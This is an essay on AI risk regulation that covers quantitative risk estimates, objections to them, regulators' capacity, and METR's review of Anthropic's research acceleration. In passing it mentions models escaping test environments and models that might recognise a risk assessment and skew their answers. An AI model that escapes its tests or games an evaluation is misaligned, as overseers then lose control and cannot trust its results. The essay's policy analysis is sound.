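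Suppose society accepts 0.01 added attacks per year from all AI models and there are ten developers. Dividing this equally gives each developer 0.001, the stricter limit in the example. The invented developer would pass if it were the only company but fail as one of ten, even with the same model and safeguard. Equal shares would also encourage companies to split up, because two small companies would get twice the allowance of one large one. Dividing by number of users would avoid that but favour established companies over newcomers.

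The developers' estimates may not add up to the total risk that AI adds. Suppose all ten offer equally capable models without safeguards, and criminals make the same 20 attempts a year with whichever model they like. The total is 0.08 attacks per year, of which AI adds 0.06. If each developer compares its model with a world without AI, it reports 0.06, and the ten reports add up to 0.6, ten times the true figure. If each compares its model with a world that already contains the other nine, all ten report zero, because the criminals would use another model instead.

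Safeguards have the same problem. If nine developers each block 90 per cent of the misuse of their models and a tenth blocks none, criminals can move to the tenth. Each of the nine could then report a large reduction in risk, even though the total number of attacks might hardly change.

A regulator that wanted to enforce a society-wide limit on risk would therefore need its own estimate of the combined risk from all models. It could publish common assumptions about the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success without AI, which governments may know more about from police and intelligence work. Each developer would then estimate only how much its model helps an attacker and how much of that help its safeguards remove. The regulator could combine these estimates in one model of how attackers choose their tools, and would have to update the result whenever a developer released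 a more capable model or weakened its safeguards.

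## What are the objections to demanding numbers, and how strong are the replies?

Critics doubt that developers' estimates would be good enough for a regulator to combine. They argue that the probabilities have no sound basis, that nobody can test the models behind them, and that a single figure looks more exact than it is. They also expect developers to skew their figures or avoid writing them down. These objections are harder to judge because most of the figures people have heard in public debate are personal forecasts of human extinction, which are very different from the estimates a regulator would need.

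### Personal forecasts and documented estimates

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and that other well-known figures had given similar numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, had estimated 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk up to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which may not mean extinction.

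Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but urged members of Congress to take notice of them. GDN Online reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and did not spell out how AI might wipe people out. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular release could therefore do little with his figure. The invented cyberattack submission from the previous section would be much more useful:

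| | Hubinger's forecast | The invented submission |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | A cyberattack costing over $1 billion |
| Period | The next decade | One year |
| Source of the risk | Mainly future AI systems | One model, with its safeguard |
| Result | Above 10% | 0.006 added attacks, with a range of 0.001 to 0.036 |
| Inputs | Not given | Number of attempts, chance of success, strength of the safeguard |

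Documenting an estimate lets other people find its mistakes, though it does not make the estimate correct. A critic who thinks criminals will make 40 attempts a year instead of 20 can change that input and see the result double. Hubinger's figure has no documented inputs to change, so a critic can only disagree with it.

Personal forecasts still have some value as evidence. Hubinger works with research that outsiders have not seen, and his concern is a good reason to investigate. But as Axios noted, a researcher may say "10 per cent" to mean enormous uncertainty, while the public hears something like a crash prediction from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

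### Is there a sound basis for the probabilities?

The most detailed case against using extinction forecasts in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction.

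One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it includes. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

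A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. The main unknowns in AI are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable theory covers those.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent.

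Forecasters' track records cannot settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

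These are strong arguments against a legal limit on extinction risk, such as the one in 100 million per year that Russell has suggested. Even the superforecasters' median estimate is about 5,000 times what that limit would allow between 2022 and 2100, so AI as a whole would exceed the limit by either group's median. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that neither median is well enough supported to justify restricting anyone.

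Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy is less secure. They argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but a reader commenting on their essay replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident about that either. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is reasonable when the proposal is to ban something, but a duty to submit an estimate restricts developers much less. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, which a reporting duty could require.

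The argument is weaker against estimates of limited harms. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fit of a reference class as a matter of degree, and criminals have attempted many cyberattacks. Analysts can use records of these attacks to estimate the number of attempts and the chance of success without the model. They can estimate how much the model helps by giving it to only some volunteers and comparing the results, and how well a safeguard works by trying to get around it.

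The records are poor, however. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants noted that estimates of the damage from past attacks vary widely between sources. Databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to establish how well they would do without it. A developer could probably estimate the risk of a cyberattack to within about a factor of ten, but hardly to within 20 per cent.

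Analysts have even less evidence about loss of control. The models that broke out of their tests in 2026 provide a few small incidents. Extrapolating from these to larger ones, as astronomers do from small asteroids, works only if the relationship between the size and frequency of events stays stable, and each new generation of models could change it.

### Models that nobody can check against outcomes

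An insurer can compare its model of flood risk with flood records. AI developers have no equivalent records, because the catastrophes they model have not happened and companies have not documented near misses well. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a basic dilemma, because nobody can show that an untested model is valid, but waiting for the outcomes that would test it defeats the purpose of having a model. They support quantitative risk modelling, so their criticisms are hard to dismiss as hostility to numbers. One of them, Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote the proposals by Touzet and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues.

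Nuclear analysts cannot confirm a very low core damage frequency from experience either, but they can check the pump and valve failure rates used to calculate it. The workshop participants suggested testing AI risk models part by part too.

Suppose the attack in the invented submission has five steps, and an attacker succeeds at each one 25 per cent of the time without the model and 33 per cent with it:

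Without the model: 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

With the model: 0.33⁵ ≈ 0.4%

These match the developer's figures. A trial of the whole attack with 500 volunteers in each group would produce about two successes with the model and perhaps one or none without it, too few to show whether the model helped. A trial of a single step would produce about 165 successes with the model and 125 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

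The trial would not show whether the developer is right to multiply the steps together. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose the developer thinks the success rate with the AI model is equally likely to be 26 or 40 per cent, and that the same rate applies to all five steps. The average for each step is still 33 per cent, but the average chance of completing the attack rises from 0.39 to about 0.57 per cent, which increases the added risk by about 60 per cent. Modelling such links properly takes a lot of data, because a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

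Analysts can also run sensitivity studies, or build several models and compare them. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. A developer could reasonably use that result to choose a safeguard, but not to show that the total risk was below a limit.

The workshop participants suggested that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because analysts can model just a small part of what might go wrong. They had no objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough, even in cybersecurity, where the categories of attack are well established. In the invented submission, the developer estimates that the model adds 0.006 attacks per year, and the more lenient limit is 0.01. If the developer's scenarios cover less than 60 per cent of the real risk, the model exceeds that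 limit.

A lower bound is still useful, but mostly when it exceeds the limit. If the listed scenarios alone exceed the limit, the missing ones can only add to the total, so the regulator has good grounds to demand more safeguards, provided the developer has not been too pessimistic about the scenarios it included. If the listed scenarios fall below the limit, the regulator learns much less. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider such estimates more suitable for comparing precautions than for certifying safety. This is a serious problem for any system that permits a release solely because the estimate is below a limit.

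There is no agreed standard to rely on either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. American nuclear regulators worked without a PRA standard for decades, but they had deterministic rules to fall back on.

### False precision

The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives the probability of an AI catastrophe to four digits, while explaining that an earlier method had understated it by more than a factor of ten. Few official submissions would be that extreme, but developers would face the same temptation to give more precise numbers than their evidence supports. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted the value of very detailed models when data are scarce. Each branch added to a model needs another input, and the result can look more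 accurate while depending on more guesses.

Readers can also misunderstand a number that its author meant loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent.

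The usual reply is that words such as "unlikely", which the EU code accepts, are no more precise than numbers and only hide disagreement. A regulator can avoid much of the false precision by asking for rounded figures and a range.

The range also shows when an estimate is too rough to use. In the invented submission, it runs from 0.001 to 0.036 added attacks per year. Despite this uncertainty, the model would clearly pass if the limit were 0.1 and fail if it were 0.0001. But the actual limit of 0.01 falls inside the range, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as the results of attempts to get around the safeguard.

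False precision is therefore a good reason not to let the best estimate decide a close case, but a weak reason to accept words instead of numbers. The uncertainty range may still be too narrow, as Lewis and colleagues found with the first American reactor study.

### Estimates that stay just under the limit

A developer that wants to release a model has an obvious interest in a low figure. With the safeguard, the invented model adds 0.006 attacks per year, six times the stricter limit of 0.001. Now suppose the developer expects 12 attempts a year instead of 20. It also assumes that the model raises the chance of success by 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.3, and that the safeguard removes 95 per cent of the added risk instead of 90:

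12 × 0.0015 × 0.05 = 0.0009

The model now passes, and nobody would have to lie to get that result. The first two changes are within the ranges the developer had already reported, and the third would be hard to disprove.

The developer might also choose its experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as malware or virology, so researchers have experimented with language models as stand-ins. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but warn that it is circular, because developers would be using AI to judge the danger of AI. More capable models might recognise that they are part of a risk assessment and give skewed answers. A developer could also try several models and report only the most reassuring answer.

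Leaving out numbers would not prevent any of this. A company can choose an easy test for a capability threshold, or decide after seeing the results that the help its model gives is not "meaningful". A change from 20 attempts to 12 is easier to catch, provided the company has to submit its inputs and explain any revisions. The workshop participants also wanted independent evaluators to challenge developers' models, and wanted to stop organisations from auditing developers they had previously advised.

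Developers are most tempted to game an estimate when a small change in it decides whether they can sell their product. The temptation is weaker under the approach Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which the estimate is one consideration among several. The risk of gaming is thus a strong argument against risk-based regulation of AI, but a much weaker one against making developers submit and defend their estimates.

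### Legal exposure

Demanding numbers could expose the most candid developers to the greatest legal risk, and others would learn to keep their estimates vague. A developer might estimate that its model has a 2 per cent chance per year of enabling a billion-dollar attack, and release it anyway. If the attack happened, the victims' lawyers could use the estimate to argue that the company foresaw the harm. They would have much weaker evidence against a company that had written "low".

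The workshop participants worried about what would happen to a developer, an outside evaluator or even a government body that disclosed a dangerous scenario before anyone had found a way to prevent it. Jackson and colleagues argue that, without legal protection, each might have strong reasons to suppress the information. They recommend a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report risks in good faith.

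The participants also pointed to aviation, where companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System was a response to that reluctance, and the participants wanted a similarly trusted third party for AI. They also suggested sharing general findings widely but limiting sensitive details, such as the exact steps of an attack, to a few technical bodies.

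A safe harbour needs limits. If it protected everything connected with an estimate, a developer could report a 20 per cent chance of disaster, release the model and escape liability. Legislators could instead protect only the act of reporting and leave the company liable for how it handled the risk. Companies that avoid estimates may also face liability, since a court could regard a developer that never assessed an obvious danger as careless.

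Some people publish forecasts despite the risk of lawsuits. Hubinger published his weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. But he was giving a personal opinion, and a company's lawyers would probably examine an official submission much more closely. Legislators could do more to resolve this objection than any of the others, because the obstacle is a legal incentive rather than a lack of data.

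### How far companies are from submitting numbers

Researchers scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues, divided equally among identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others reviewed them.

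Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The results on quantitative risk tolerance were much lower:

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A maximum acceptable risk, with numbers for both severity and probability | All 12 companies scored 0% |
| A scenario in words with a maximum probability | No company scored above 10% |
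| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users get around them | No company scored above 10% |

OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severe harm but did not state what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggested that companies could borrow governance methods from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

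One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

The researchers based these scores only on the companies' frameworks, so a company with careful internal estimates could score badly, and one that ignored its own promises could score well. They also chose criteria that favour numerical limits, so a zero means that a company is far from that ideal, not that its models are dangerous. The assessment closed before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Companies that signed the EU code may also have given the AI Office estimates that the public cannot see.

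Later ratings show little change. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again ranked Anthropic first overall and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No major developer received more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI led on risk assessment, but the institute credited this to a broader set of tests and more work with outside testers, not to estimates of how likely harm is.

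## Could AI regulators check the estimates they receive?

The AI Office can demand a developer's risk estimate, but no AI regulator can yet review one as thoroughly as the NRC can review a reactor owner's PRA. The NRC has an agreed standard, trained reviewers, its own plant models, access to the licensee's records, decades of failure data and the power to refuse a request. AI regulators have only some of these. METR, a non-profit with no legal powers, carried out one of the most thorough outside checks of a developer's claims so far, working inside Anthropic with the company's consent.

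### What the public bodies have

Four public bodies are the most likely to see a frontier developer's safety evidence. The AI Office enforces the EU's rules and can call on a scientific panel of independent experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but do not regulate developers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, which the state's Attorney General enforces.

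| Needed for a check | AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard for risk estimates | "State of the art", undefined | International standards in preparation | Voluntary guidance | Each developer's own framework |
| Qualified reviewers | Own staff, scientific panel, outside experts | Own technical staff | Own technical staff | Staff of existing state offices |
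| Independent risk model | None public | None public | None public | None public |
| Access to models and records | Legal power to demand both | By agreement | By agreement | Written summaries |
| Incident data | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |
| Power to refuse a release | Can restrict a model but does not license it | None | None | None |

The lack of a standard would hamper a reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (roughly, a model having harmful aims in most situations without anyone noticing) "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

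Suppose one reviewer takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 75 per cent, and another takes them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent. The chance that a model has such aims and that the safeguards would fail to contain it is then:

First reviewer: 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25 per cent

Second reviewer: 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25 per cent

The reviewers could accept Anthropic's claims and still disagree about the risk by a factor of nine. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to give a range for each phrase. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

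AISI plans to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister did not say whether the standards would cover risk estimates. Agreement could take a while. ASME and ANS started work on PRA standards in 1998, and the edition that the NRC endorses dates from 2009.

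The AI Office has the strongest rights of access. If a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, the Office can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or by examining source code, and can appoint outside experts to do so. The scientific panel can also send the Office a formal alert about a model that appears to pose a risk at EU level. AISI tests the most capable models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In September British MPs proposed asking four developers whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

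Access to a model would let a regulator check only part of an estimate. For the invented cyberattack submission, AISI could test how much the model helps an attacker and how easily people get around the safeguard, but testing the model would not show how many criminals will attempt an attack.

Incident reports could help with that, and both the EU and California require them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. To calculate how often incidents happen, a regulator also needs to know how many times one could have happened. If a developer reports four escapes from its test environments, the regulator needs to know whether they happened in 400 test runs or 400,000. Nuclear analysts can calculate how often a pump fails because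 they know how often operators tried to start it.

### Staff and money

The NRC is also much larger than any of the AI bodies. In fiscal year 2024 it had about 2,800 staff and a budget of about $944 million, of which it recovered more than $800 million in fees from licensees and applicants. Congress set aside up to $10 million that year for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The British government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the figures for the AI bodies are early ones and most NRC staff do not review PRAs.

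In 2024 the European Commission planned for the AI Office to have about 140 staff across several units, only one of which specialises in AI safety. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had a little over 125 staff, and the chairs of the EU code's drafting groups called for 200, including 100 in the safety unit. The Office's workload has grown since then, because it gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and has already sent developers two rounds of formal questions.

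Regulators can get expertise from outside organisations. METR, for example, is a partner of AISI and gives the AI Office technical assistance. But METR is small, and AI companies supply the access and computing credits it uses for its own evaluations.

### How METR gained access to Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Its check of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release was much narrower. METR (2026) wrote in its September summary that it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

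The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour in each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the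 data it received, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews.

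### What METR estimated

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025:

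| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or what to assume about task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when a distribution captures their uncertainty about pump failure rates but not about how operators behave.

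The result of 1.4 has at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later jump look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also thought that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Suppose scores rose 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If a more typical earlier rate were 13 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

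METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that the central finding is significant but cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

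Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough cross-check. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power. If algorithms alone caused overall progress to double, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the necessary speed-up in labour is:

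2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest improvements get used up first. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The two figures match well, but neither is reliable. Cotra calls her own very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR had good reason to be wary of them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI-assisted research. One of METR's main objections was that Anthropic relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, even though earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

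### The gap between the public and private reports

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

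METR could compare that sentence with the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the acceleration could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

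The public statement that research had sped up "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but it would also be true of a company whose research had sped up by only 20 per cent. Anthropic's estimate was within 2 per cent of its threshold, and the uncertainty was far greater than that. The NRC examines a request more closely as the calculated risk nears a limit, but readers of the public report could not tell that Anthropic was close to its threshold.

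In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

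### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR could disclose where the redactions were. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. They can dispute METR's benchmark analysis but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

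Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for not publishing the details than ordinary commercial secrecy, since publication could add to the risk METR was investigating, but it is a weaker reason for withholding them from public authorities. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the missing material, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

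Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that a company with a good reason not to publish something can still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. Similarly, NRC staff can audit records that the public never sees. The AI Office might be able to use its formal powers to obtain the same evidence if it needed it to assess whether Anthropic was complying with the law.

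Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A reviewer with legal powers could have insisted on finishing it.

The assessment is encouraging evidence that a few skilled people can find a misleading statement within weeks if they see the underlying data. But METR was checking a rate of progress, which Anthropic can measure with frequent tests, and there are no comparable measurements for a probability of catastrophe. Even for the rate of progress, reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of harm would also depend on how attackers behave and how well safeguards hold, so its range would probably be wider.

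### Conflicts of interest

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That last conflict is the hardest to manage, because METR needs a company's data to do this kind of work.

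Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own conditions for outside evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, and they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Reactor owners have similar control over their peer review teams, but the NRC can then do its own review.

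People also move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in a published letter (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for developers, so a ban on hiring them would leave regulators less able to spot weak arguments. Disclosure and waiting periods between jobs would probably do more good.

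### Who should build and check the risk models

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that developers should build at least the baseline risk models. Outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend these models using independent information.

The licensed verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would create could fill the outside role. A legal right of access would free them from the dependence on goodwill that METR described. But if each developer chose and paid its own verifier, a strict verifier might lose clients to a lenient one, even if both held a licence. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random. A regulator could keep a pool of licensed verifiers, exclude any with recent ties to the developer, and draw one at random from the rest. The pool would have to be large enough to leave several verifiers to draw from, which may not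 be possible for narrow subjects such as biological weapons.

Developers could still pay for the work without choosing who does it. The NRC charges fees to the companies it regulates and employs the reviewers itself. Suppose an AI regulator hired 50 reviewers at a full cost of $300,000 each and divided the bill among ten developers:

50 × $300,000 ÷ 10 = $1.5 million per developer per year

A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be less than 0.05 per cent of its annual spending. Recruiting the 50 people would be harder than raising the money, because developers compete for the same experts.

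A shared reference model would help reviewers spot unusual estimates. For example, if the reference model assumed 20 serious cyberattacks a year and a developer assumed 5, the developer would have to explain the difference. The workshop participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on several independently built models. Using several models reduces the chance that every developer copies the same error, provided the models do not all rely on the same data. But the participants also noted that governments with an interest in low estimates can put pressure on a body that works by consensus.

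Better access is the remedy that has advanced furthest. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Regulators could have a second cleared team rerun the analysis on the same confidential data, which would make the results repeatable without publishing secrets. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can rerun the November assessment in this way.

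### Keeping up with new models

The review itself may be the slowest part of a check. A reactor hardly changes while the NRC reviews a licence request, but during METR's 11-week assessment Anthropic published safety documents for at least two new models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it made about as much progress in those 11 weeks as it would previously have made in 22.

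METR's effort gives a rough idea of how many people regular checks would take. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. Suppose the AI Office spent the same effort on each of the code's four compulsory risks at ten companies:

27.5 × 4 × 10 = 1,100 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, that is 25 full-time reviewers for one round of checks. Two rounds a year, to match the six-monthly updates the code requires for the most capable models, would take 50 reviewers. The 100 people the chairs wanted in the safety unit could manage this and still have time for incidents and enforcement. But METR already knew Anthropic well, so a first review of an unfamiliar company would probably take longer.

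The workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model both on fixed dates and when the evidence changes, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable model or someone documents a new kind of attack. If a new AI model differs little from the last one, reviewers could check only the inputs that have changed, much as a reactor owner needs a new peer review only for the upgraded parts of its PRA. They would first have to confirm that the difference is small, because a developer in a hurry to release has an incentive to say it is.

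Release dates are also a poor guide to when a check is needed. METR recorded when most Anthropic employees gained access to each model, because a model can help with research inside the company long before its public release, and some models are never released. A regulator that waited for a release might not finish reviewing a model until after the company had used it to help build the next one.
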